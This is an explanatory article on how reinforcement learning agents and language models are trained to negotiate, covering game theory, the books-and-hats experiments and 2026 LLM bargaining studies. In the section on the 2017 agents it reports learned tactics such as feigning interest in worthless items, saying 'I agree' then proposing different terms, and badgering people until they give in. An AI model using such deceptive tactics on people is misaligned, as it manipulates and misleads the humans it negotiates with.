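# How reinforcement learning agents negotiate and agree on joint actions

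## What does it mean for learning agents to reach an agreement?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. When several agents share an environment and their rewards differ, each can often do better by reaching an agreement with the others than by acting alone. They may have goods to divide, or a plan that works only if every agent does its part. Research on how agents reach such agreements takes its training procedures from reinforcement learning and most of its vocabulary for judging the result from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

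Saying that a learning agent prefers one deal to another means only that the first brings it more reward. The agent need not have wishes in the ordinary sense.

### One learner, then several

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations in which the agent can find itself), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its next action or word. Training looks for a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

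$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, illustrates the model with a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the right-hand cell and no other rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. The left-hand cell is worth about 0.857. Someone who knows the probabilities can calculate these values, but a learning agent has to estimate them by walking the corridor many times. This works because the corridor stays the same while the agent learns.

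With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the stochastic game. Each agent has its own set of actions. The joint action is the combination of actions that all the agents take at one step, and the next state depends on it. Each agent also receives its own reward, which depends on the joint action. Garrido-Merchán attributes all the difficulties of the multi-agent case to the joint action and the separate rewards.

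The first difficulty is that, for each agent, the other agents are part of the environment. If their policies stay fixed, ordinary single-agent methods suffice, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out. Usually, though, the others are learning too. Suppose an agent learns to demand two thirds of the goods because its partner gives way whenever it does. Over the same negotiations, the partner learns that refusing earns a higher reward, so what the first agent learned about it is no longer true. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It also spoils the records of past play that many algorithms repeatedly learn from, since those records describe joint behaviour that the agents no longer follow.

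Learning agents usually train by self-play, practising against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, report that methods of this family perform well with neural networks even though no theorem guarantees it. However, an agent's self-play score depends on its partner's policy as well as its own. In one small game that Garrido-Merchán works through, a pair of policies earns the first player 6.71, but the most that player could guarantee itself against a fully competent opponent is 4.74. Self-play scores can mislead in negotiation for the same reason. Two copies that both concede readily may reach excellent deals with each other, but their scores are a poor guide to how either would fare with a stranger.

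### Wanting the same deal and wanting different ones

Two robots that meet in a corridor must both keep left or both keep right, and neither cares which. If they meet at a narrow door, each would rather go through first, but both prefer either order to standing there. The corridor is a pure coordination problem, and the door is a bargaining problem. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) defines both in terms of Pareto-optimal equilibria. An equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no agent can do better without another doing worse. Both kinds of problem have several Pareto-optimal equilibria. Agents are indifferent between them in pure coordination, but in bargaining they disagree about which one to reach, while sharing an interest in reaching one.

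Pure coordination is the easier of the two, but independent learners can still fail at it. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which two agents each pick one of three actions and both receive the number in the table.

| | Second picks A | Second picks B | Second picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First picks A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **First picks B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **First picks C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A single controller choosing for both agents would take the payoff of 10 immediately. Two separate learners start by choosing at random, and against a random partner A averages −3.33, B averages −4.67 and C averages 1.33. Each therefore learns to favour C, and the pair ends up with 4. In this game, one message proposing A before play would be enough to get them to 10, because neither agent has any reason to mislead the other or refuse.

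At the opposite extreme, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the parties have nothing to agree about. Such pure conflict is rarer than its prominence in research might suggest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observed that the vast majority of simple two-player games involve either common interest or mixed motives. Yet about 10 to 15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

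A designer who controls all the agents can remove the bargaining problem by making them prosocial rather than self-interested, which means rewarding each agent for the sum of everyone's scores instead of only its own. The same outcome is then best for all of them, so they face at most a coordination problem. This is often sensible engineering, but it replaces the original game with a different one, and it is not possible when the agents belong to different owners.

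### The terms of a negotiation

A protocol sets the rules for who may propose what and when, and for what counts as agreement. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), for example, two parties talk freely about how to split a set of items. Each then separately enters the split they agreed on, and both score zero if the entries differ.

In another common protocol, the parties take turns making offers, and one can calculate how much the rules alone contribute to the result. Suppose two agents divide a pie, and each rejection multiplies its value by a discount factor δ. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer, so if the proposer's share is x, refusing is worth δx to the responder. The proposer therefore offers δx and keeps x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer takes two thirds of the pie when δ = 0.5, 0.526 when δ = 0.9, and only 0.5025 when δ = 0.99.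 Garrido-Merchán concludes that a negotiation result means almost nothing without the protocol and the discount factor. This seems fair, because an observer who did not know the rules could easily mistake the proposer's two-thirds share for a sign of skill.

The no-deal payoff is what an agent receives if the parties don't reach an agreement. The surplus is the parties' combined gain from a deal over their no-deal payoffs. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. It is a poor measure on its own because an agent that accepts any offer will score well. Average reward among completed deals is also misleading, because it leaves out failed negotiations and so favors agents that hold out for better terms. If the no-deal payoff is 0, an agent that earns 8 points per deal but closes only half its negotiations averages 4 points per negotiation, while one that earns 6 points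 per deal and closes 90% averages 5.4.

### Splitting three books, three hats and a ball

Suppose two parties must divide three books, three hats and a ball. The first party values each book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 1. The second values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 1. The whole pool is worth 10 to each party, and each gets 0 if they don't reach a deal.

Whole items allow 32 different splits. Suppose the first party takes two books and a hat and leaves the rest. It gets 5 and the second party gets 6, which looks reasonable. But if the first party takes all three books and nothing else, it gets 6 and the second party gets 7, so the mixed split was worse for both. Of the 32 splits only eight are Pareto optimal:

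| The first party takes | Worth to first | Worth to second | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 book | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 books | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 books | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| 3 books, the ball | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| 3 books, the ball, 1 hat | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 books, the ball, 2 hats | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| everything | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Pareto optimality rules out waste and says nothing about fairness, as the top and bottom rows show. To choose among the eight takes a further principle, and the one that researchers use most comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their no-deal payoffs. If a deal gives the parties u₁ and u₂, and no deal gives them d₁ and d₂, the solution is the deal that achieves

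$$\max \; (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2), \qquad u_1 \ge d_1,\; u_2 \ge d_2.$$

Maximizing the product of the parties' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. The chosen deal must be Pareto optimal. The rule must treat the parties alike when their positions are alike. The choice must not depend on the scale used to measure either party's payoffs. It must also stay the same if deals that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable. The condition about scale helps explain why the rule multiplies the gains. Doubling all of one party's numbers doubles every product, so the same deal still wins, whereas a rule that added the gains would favour whoever had the larger numbers.

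Nash's proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that failing to agree gives (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product of gains gives (1, 1). No available deal can have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would then have a product above 1. All the deals therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one edge on the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, (1, 1) would be the only solution that satisfied efficiency and symmetry. The real deals are a part of the square that includes (1, 1), so by the fourth condition (1, 1) is also the solution when only those deals are available.

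For the books and hats, the largest product is 42, and two deals reach it. In both, the first party takes the books and the second takes the hats, but the ball can go to either. The solution therefore may not be unique when the items are indivisible. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that the parties can also agree on lotteries, which makes the set of possible outcomes convex (any point on a straight line between two possible outcomes is also possible). *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes the same step for finite sets of items. In the example, the parties would toss a coin for the ball. Each would then expect 6.5, which raises the product to 42.25, higher than under any other arrangement.

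A protocol that accepts only whole-item splits, such as the one Lewis and colleagues used, doesn't let agents agree to flip a coin for the ball. Two agents could then both aim for the Nash bargaining solution, each insist on the version that gives it the ball, and both end up with nothing.

The solution depends on the no-deal payoffs as well as the items. If the first party has an outside offer worth 4, the tie breaks in its favour, because the split worth 7 and 6 now has a product of 3 × 6 = 18, against 2 × 7 = 14 for the split worth 6 and 7. If the outside offer rises to 6, the solution moves to the split worth 8 and 4. The first party gets one more hat because it has a better alternative to a deal, even though it values the items the same as before.

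The Nash solution is limited as a description of what learning agents will do. Nash assumed two highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and agents in training often have none of these. Other principles include maximising the smaller of the two gains and, for larger groups, the Shapley value, which gives each member a share equal to its average contribution. The Nash solution is most useful as a benchmark for measuring how far a pair of agents fell short or how much one gained at the other's expense.

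### Talk, promises and keeping them

When each side's values are private, the parties have to exchange information to find good deals. The simplest way is cheap talk, which means sending messages that don't directly affect payoffs, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked. How much these messages can convey depends on how closely the parties' interests align. Suppose a sender sees which of two equally likely states holds, a receiver must pick the matching action, and both earn 1 if the receiver picks correctly and 0 otherwise. They earn 0.5 on average if the receiver guesses, and 1 if the sender uses a different message for each state and the receiver acts on it. Even with fully shared interests, it is also an equilibrium for the sender to send random messages and the receiver to ignore them, since neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

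Messages become coarser when interests diverge. In a classic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which Garrido-Merchán recounts, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, but the sender wants a somewhat higher one. If their preferred actions differ by 0.05, the sender can credibly distinguish at most three ranges of the number. If they differ by 0.25, it can convey nothing, however large its vocabulary. A party that announces how much it values the hats is in a similar position, because it may gain from exaggerating.

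Agents that reach an agreement may still have a reason to break it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. Both would agree to cooperate, but if they play once and nothing enforces the agreement, each does better by breaking it, whatever the other does. A binding agreement, which the parties cannot break once it is made, would secure them 3 each. In the item-splitting game, every deal is binding because the program that runs the game awards points according to the agreed split. In other settings, agents may need a contract, which is an agreed restriction on their later actions or an agreed payment that depends on those actions.

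Reaching an agreement therefore takes three steps. First, the agents must find a deal that leaves each of them better off than it would be without one, which can be hard when values are private and there are many possible deals. Second, they must all accept the same deal, although each might get more by holding out. Third, they must carry it out, a step that is tested in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the books and hats negotiation.

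## What did the first negotiating dialogue agents learn?

In 2017 Lewis and colleagues, mostly at Facebook's AI research laboratory, trained neural networks to play the books-and-hats game in English and tested them on people. The networks generated their replies directly from the words they read, whereas earlier programs that negotiated in natural language translated each sentence into a hand-designed code before choosing a move. The networks were small and learned all their English from the game, unlike the large language models that researchers have since trained to bargain.

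### Imitating people

The experiment began with human data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where workers held 5,808 negotiations over 2,236 scenarios. They earned 15 cents per negotiation, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. Each scenario had a pool of five to seven items, and each party had private values for them that added up to 10 over the whole pool. Every item had value for at least one party and some had value for both, so the two could never both score 10. Both scored zero if they entered conflicting deals at the end or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns. The workers agreed in 80.1% of the dialogues, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto optimal.

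Lewis and colleagues turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each party's side. Each example began with six numbers giving the count of each type of item and its value to that party. The conversation followed, with markers for who wrote what, and then the final split. A recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, learned to predict each word from the six numbers and everything said so far. Another part of the network read the finished conversation and predicted the split. To speak, the agent drew a word according to the predicted probabilities, added it to the conversation and repeated this until it produced an end-of-turn marker.

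This is imitation, or supervised learning, and it doesn't reward the agent for getting a good deal. The resulting agent wrote fluent English (76% of its messages in self-play were word-for-word copies from the training data) but conceded too easily. One cause is that there are only a few ways to say yes and many ways to make a counter-offer, so "deal" often has a higher probability than any particular counter-offer, even where most people would have kept bargaining.

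### Training for points

The second stage was reinforcement learning. Two copies of the imitation model negotiated with each other, and only one of them learned. Lewis and colleagues kept the other fixed because updating both made their messages drift away from English. After each dialogue, a method called REINFORCE adjusted the learner according to its score. If the dialogue was T words long and the learner scored r points, the word it produced at position t received the credit

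$$R_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

where μ is the average score so far and γ = 0.95 is the discount factor. The update then changed the network's parameters θ in the direction

$$\sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, g)$$

which makes the word xₜ more probable in that context if its credit is positive and less probable if it is negative. Here g stands for the six numbers that describe the items and their values.

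If the learner scores 8 when its average is 6, its last word gets a credit of 2 and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.2. If the negotiation fails instead, the last word gets −6. This method is blunt because it makes every word in a successful dialogue more likely, including those that did harm. The learner can distinguish the useful words from the rest only over many dialogues, and it had 4,086 simulated conversations. After every four of these updates, Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update on the human dialogues to keep the agent's language close to English.

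The agent can also plan while it talks, using a method called dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, it generates 10 candidate messages. For each one, it simulates 5 complete continuations of the conversation, playing both parties, because the network learned to predict both sides' words. It calculates its score at the end of each continuation, gives less weight to endings in which the agreed split is unclear, and sends the candidate with the highest average. Rollouts need no further training, so they work with both the imitation model and the reinforcement learner.

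### Better deals, and fewer of them

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on scenarios kept out of training. The agents negotiated first with the imitation model and then with people who were told their partners were human. The scores below are averages out of 10 and count failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Agreement rate | Score against people | People's score | Agent's score per deal | Agreement rate with people |
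|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 57.2% |

Each addition helped against the imitation model, and the agent with both scored almost twice as much as its partner (8.3 to 4.2). It also outscored people, by 4.6 to 4.2, but the imitation agent scored slightly more against people, even though it lost to them. The strongest agent got 8.0 points per deal and closed 57.2% of its negotiations, for an average of about 4.6 points per negotiation. The imitation agent got 6.2 points per deal and closed 76.5%, for an average of 4.7. The strongest agent's 29% higher score per deal did not quite make up for closing 25% fewer deals. People's scores differed much more, averaging 5.8 with the imitation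 agent and 4.2 with the strongest one.

In negotiations with people, the agents that Lewis and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning earned more points per deal than the imitation agent. Lewis and colleagues presented them as the first such agents to outperform imitation with people, but both had a lower overall score than the imitation agent. Only the agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning had a higher one.

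The strongest agent's 8.0 points per deal may overstate how well it negotiates. An agent that insists on the items it values most will close deals mainly in scenarios where its partner wants something else, and in those scenarios both sides can do well. Consistent with this, the share of Pareto-optimal deals rose from 66.2% for the imitation agent to 82.4% for the strongest agent. The strongest agent might not have kept its 8.0 points per deal if it had closed more deals.

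In one transcript, the agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. It asked for the book and the hat. Its human partner refused and offered it everything except the book. The agent repeated its demand, the partner gave in, and the agent scored 10 to the partner's 6. The agent often just rephrased the same demand each turn, and many people walked away with zero points rather than give in. Sometimes it opened a message with "I agree" and then proposed something different, which frustrated its partners. Lewis and colleagues also saw it feign interest in items that were worth nothing to it.

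### How a soft partner teaches stubbornness

Training did not penalize the agent for stubbornness, because its only partner was the imitation model. As the agents in the table get tougher, their agreement rate with that model rises from 87.9% to 94.4%, while their agreement rate with people falls from 76.5% to 57.2%. Rollouts have the same weakness, because the simulated partner comes from the same data as the imitation model.

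Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, attribute the softness to the data. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a model that imitates them learns to accept almost any deal. In one of their examples, the imitation model values the only hat at 7, each of three balls at 1 and the two books at nothing. It accepts the books and lets its partner have the rest. A person would have had no reason to accept, since refusing would also have scored zero. When Chawla and colleagues had two copies of the standard reinforcement learner negotiate with each other, both kept repeating their demands until they ran out of turns.

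Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* that online workers have an incentive to settle quickly and move on to the next job, so the dialogues contain little hard bargaining. They also note that as the learner explores, it makes moves that weren't in its fixed partner's training data. The partner has no sensible response to these moves, so it can't punish badgering, and the learner keeps doing it.

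### Separating strategy from wording

Reinforcement learning had also damaged the agents' language, and researchers first tried to fix this. When a single network decides both what to propose and how to phrase it, an update meant to improve the offer also changes the grammar.

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) splits the agent into three parts. A parser uses simple rules to reduce each incoming sentence to a coarse move, so that "How about $150?" becomes a proposal with a price of 150. A neural network called the manager picks the next move based on the moves so far. A generator then finds a sentence that a person once used for that kind of move in a similar context and fills in the details. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it can't degrade the sentences.

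He and colleagues compared this design with a word-by-word network on the books-and-hats game and on a new set of 6,682 human dialogues about the prices of second-hand goods and other listings from the website Craigslist. The word-by-word agents became incoherent. On the Craigslist task, three sentences made up 81.6% of the output of the agent trained to maximise its own score. The modular agent stayed coherent, and people rated its behaviour as more human, giving it 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the word-by-word agent.

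However, it was just as stubborn. When dividing books and hats with people, it reached agreement in 38% of negotiations, against 33% for the word-by-word agent. (Neither figure is directly comparable with the 2017 results, because He and colleagues left out the interleaved supervised updates and the rollouts.) On the Craigslist task, the modular agent got its full target price whenever it closed a deal, but it closed a deal in only 22% of negotiations. Both agents lost a point in training whenever a negotiation failed, but an agent learns little from that penalty when its practice partner usually gives in after it insists for a few rounds.

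The version that worked best with people used no reinforcement learning. A model trained on human dialogues chose the type of move, and hand-written rules filled in the content. After a disagreement, the rules had the agent give up the item that mattered least to it relative to the item's estimated value for the partner, and take one that the partner seemed not to want. This agent reached agreement with people in 72% of negotiations, and both it and its partners averaged 5.2 points. The reinforcement learner averaged 3.3.

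*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) makes a similar separation without hand-written categories. Its network first picks one of 50 codes and then writes a sentence to fit it. The network learns the codes from the reply that followed each message in the human dialogues and the deal that looked likely at that point, so messages with the same effect tend to share a code even if their wording differs. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of code.

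The codes also improved rollouts. When an agent draws ten candidate messages word by word, they may all paraphrase the same offer, which leaves it little to choose between. Candidates with different codes are more likely to be different offers. Using the codes raised the average score from 7.81 to 8.41 against a partner without rollouts.

In 1,415 dialogues with people, the new agent scored 6.26 with reinforcement learning and 7.45 with rollouts, compared with 6.01 and 6.99 for a word-by-word network. As in the first experiment, planning during the conversation raised scores more than training beforehand. The new agent repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for a learner of the older type. This suggests that it badgered people less, but Yarats and Lewis give no agreement rates with people, so it is hard to say whether fewer people walked away. Their scores may also measure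 something different from those of 2017, when a word-by-word agent with rollouts averaged 5.2 against people across all dialogues and 7.1 across those that ended in a deal.

### Changing the practice partner

To address trouble that comes from the partner, Kwon and colleagues let the partner learn during training. Their agents exchange coarse moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree, end) instead of sentences. After a batch of negotiations, the method selects those in which the learner made the moves to which the partner assigned the lowest probability. An expert program takes over the partner's side of these dialogues and plays them to the end, and the partner then trains on the results. The next time the learner badgers it, the partner is more likely to disagree or end the conversation. Kwon and colleagues report higher scores and more Pareto-optimal deals than with ordinary supervised or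 reinforcement learning, against both simulated partners and people. The method still depended on a source of good examples, because the expert was trained on better dialogues.

Chawla and colleagues trained six agents without an expert, one for each combination of two reward rules and three practice partners. The self-interested rule rewarded an agent with its own score, while the fair rule subtracted three quarters of the gap between the two parties' scores. Under the fair rule, an agent that scores 8 while its partner scores 4 gets a reward of 5, less than the 6 it would get if both scored 6.

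The practice partner was either the imitation model or an agent already trained under the fair rule or the self-interested rule. Any conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides scored zero. Each agent completed about 16,000 practice negotiations and then negotiated with between 90 and 103 people.

| Reward rule | Practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | No deal |
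|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Self-interested | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Self-interested | Self-interested agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Self-interested agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The first row shows the standard method of 2017. When the agent practices with a stubborn partner instead of a soft one, the share of failed negotiations falls by half, although the agent is still rewarded only for its own points. Two stubborn agents run out of turns and get nothing, so the agent learns to give something up. In one conversation, a human partner valued the only book at 10 and everything else at zero. The agent first asked for the book and the ball, then gave up the book for the ball and two hats. It scored 7 and the person scored 10.

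The second row supports the same explanation. The self-interested agent that trained with a fair partner, which is also accommodating, had the most failures.

These results support a narrower claim than the study's title suggests. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly across the six designs, but their human partners earned about 1.5 points more with the self-interested agent trained against a stubborn partner than with the standard one. Agents with the fair reward had even fewer failures, whichever partner they trained with, and people liked them better. On this evidence, an agent's owner has little reason to prefer one of these methods unless they care about the people on the other side as well as their own score.

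The study also suggests that the 2017 agreement rates may understate how often people and agents agreed. In nearly 30% of its cases, the person and the agent entered different final deals, mostly because one of them had made a mistake. Chawla and colleagues corrected these cases by hand. Lewis and colleagues counted a deal only when the two entries matched, so some of their failed negotiations may have been misunderstandings rather than refusals. This might partly explain why the same kind of reinforcement learner failed to agree with 33% of people in 2017 and only 20% in 2023, though the two studies also recruited participants from different platforms.

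An agent trained with a single stubborn partner still experiences only one kind of partner. Chawla and colleagues wanted an agent that could judge what kind of partner it faced and concede accordingly, so they tried varying the partner during training. Training became unstable, and they suspected that conversations in this game are too short for an agent to learn much about the other side.

### Offers without language

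In another line of research, agents exchange offers in a fixed format instead of conversing. This removes the grammar problem and makes it practical to train against many partners.

In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Lanctot and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Their method builds a pool of policies, starting with a simple one, such as making random offers. It trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the first, then adds the new policy to the pool. The next policy trains against a mixture of the pool's members. One way to choose the mixture is to look for the Nash bargaining solution among the policies found so far.

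During a negotiation, the agent uses a network to guess the hidden values, searches ahead through possible offers and replies, and updates its estimate of which policy in the pool its opponent most resembles. When negotiating with people, the best of these agents achieved combined scores and products of gains comparable to those that people achieved with each other. Lewis and colleagues' strongest agent had won its negotiations by leaving both sides with less, so these agents are an improvement, though in a game without persuasion or misunderstandings.

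Researchers had trained each of these agents for a single task, either dividing books, hats and balls or settling the price of a Craigslist listing. Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for problems it had never seen. A problem in their sense is a list of issues with several options for each. A job contract, for instance, might have a salary, a start date and a number of working days. If an offer ω picks option v_b for each issue b, its value to a party is

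$$u(\omega) = \sum_{b} w(b)\, w_b(v_b)$$

where w(b) is the weight of the issue and w_b(v_b) is the score of the option, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The weights add up to 1. If salary has a weight of 0.6, an offer with the best salary and the worst of everything else is worth 0.6.

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so one built for three issues cannot handle a problem with five. Earlier learning agents either worked on only one problem or chose only how much value to demand, leaving a separate program to find a matching offer. Renting and colleagues represented each problem as a graph in which every option has a node connected to the node for its issue, and every issue's node is connected to one central node. An option's node records how much the agent values it, whether it appeared in either side's last offer, and how often each side has proposed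 it.

The same small network runs at every node and passes information between neighbouring nodes. The agent uses the network's scores for the options to compose an offer, and uses the central node to decide whether to accept the opponent's offer. Nodes of the same kind share parameters, so the number of parameters does not depend on the size of the problem.

The parties took turns making offers for up to 40 rounds, and both got zero if they hadn't agreed by then. The problems were random, with between 200 and 1,000 possible deals. Renting and colleagues first trained and tested the policy against four simple opponents. One made random offers, and the other three lowered their demands over time at different rates. On new problems, the policy did well against all four.

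Renting and colleagues then added the entrants from the 2022 round of an annual competition for negotiating programs, and the policy did much worse, even against the four simple opponents it had handled well before. They think the policy had too little information about its opponent, since its input included only the last offers and some frequencies, not the order of the opponent's concessions. Many competition programs also hold out until shortly before the deadline. A learner then has to make a long run of moves that achieve nothing before one earns a reward, and trial and error is bad at finding such sequences. The 2017 learner had the opposite problem, because its partner conceded so readily that the learner had nothing to learn about conceding.

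*Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, covers this work and two other methods for automating the design of negotiators. It concludes that learned strategies carry over to unfamiliar problems and opponents, and that reinforcement learning is the most promising of the methods because it requires the least human design. The policy's main weakness is still adapting to different types of opponent. None of the tests involved people, who may use tactics that no program in the competitions uses.

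The thesis also questions the usual measure of an agent, its average score over a tournament. That average depends on who else takes part, and a single number per agent can't show that A does better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A new agent may come top only because it has specialised in the opponents in that tournament. The 2017 results are an extreme example of how much scores depend on the partner, since the same agent averaged 8.3 against one kind and 4.6 against another. Failed negotiations were still common in Renting's own tournaments, where the top agent ended about 11% of its negotiations without a deal. An agent designed to maximise the combined score would avoid some of these failures, but competitors could exploit that agent.

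Renting suggests giving the policy the full history of offers, so that it can recognise its opponent, and training it by self-play instead of against a fixed set of opponents. Lewis and colleagues kept one side fixed during training so that their agents' English would not degrade. Agents that exchange only structured offers don't have this problem, so both sides can learn at once.

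## What changes when large language models are trained to bargain?

The agents of 2017 had to learn English and bargaining from the same few thousand dialogues. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from a vast amount of writing and then to follow instructions. It starts out fluent, so a written prompt is enough to make it haggle, though it often haggles badly. In one test, researchers prompted a model to buy a bottle of cologne listed at $70 and gave it a private budget of $56. The model offered $50. When the seller asked for $60, the model raised its offer to $56 and added that this was its maximum budget. The seller's cost was $23.24, so it accepted, and the buyer gained nothing because it had spent its whole budget.

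Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report this example in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They then trained the same model by reinforcement learning. The trained buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then to $30, and got the bottle at that price.

Three other studies from 2026 trained models in similar ways. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) again uses single-item trade, with the model as either buyer or seller. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) uses models of four sizes as sellers, bargaining over contracts with 7 to 10 terms. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of tasks. Its small model divides books and hats or camping supplies, agrees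 on prices in two different markets, settles a job contract and schedules meetings.

### From a deal to a policy update

At the start of each negotiation, a program picks something to trade and gives each side private numbers, such as the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will take. On its turn, a model writes a message together with a formal move (an offer, an acceptance or a refusal) that the program can read. Without the formal move, it could be unclear whether a price mentioned in the message is an offer. When the negotiation ends, the program computes the reward from the final terms, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

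For Liu and colleagues' buyer, with budget B, seller's cost C and final price P, the reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

cut off at −1 and 1. The cologne at $56 earns 0, and at $30 it earns 26/32.76, or about 0.79. No deal earns 0. An offer above the budget or a move in the wrong format ends the negotiation with −1. In some scenarios the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, and there any deal earns −1.

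Three of the studies turn rewards into learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model plays the same scenario several times, eight in the work of Liu and colleagues and of Bergemann and colleagues, and each attempt i receives the credit

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where R̄ is the average reward of the group and σ_R its standard deviation. If four attempts end without a deal and four earn 0.5, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so each failure gets −1 and each deal +1. Lewis and colleagues had compared each score with an average over all scenarios, so an agent could get credit merely for drawing an easy one. GRPO compares attempts at the same scenario.

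As in 2017, the credit applies to every word of the attempt. For the word at position t, the update maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here ρ_t is the word's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping removes the benefit of moving this ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term penalises drift from the starting model, and Liu and colleagues set it to zero. Hua and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method with the same clipping. PPO replaces the group average with the output of a critic, a second network trained to predict a negotiation's score.

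| Study | Model and role | What the parties negotiate | Reward for no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 30B, buyer | Price of one product | 0 |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B and 14B, buyer or seller | Price of one product | 0 |
| Hua and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B, role varies | Six different tasks | 0, or a set payoff for walking away |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Gemma 4, 2.3B to 31B, seller | Contracts with 7 to 10 terms | −0.3 |

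The sizes count parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, in billions (B).

### Lower openings and firmer limits

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer for 60 steps of 512 negotiations each, always against an untrained copy of the same model. They blocked any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's arithmetic mistakes.

At first, the buyer made opening offers close to its budget. Within about 12 training steps it had learned to open much lower, and sellers began to walk away. The agreement rate was lowest between steps 12 and 20, while conversations grew longer. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and the agreement rate recovered. From step 30 the opening offers fell again, but this time the agreement rate stayed near 90%.

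On products kept out of training, the buyer's share of the available gain in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%, and its agreement rate from 73% to 92%. It went over budget in about 10% of negotiations before training and almost never afterwards. GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model from OpenAI, also reached agreement in 92% of its negotiations with this seller but got only 44% of the gain.

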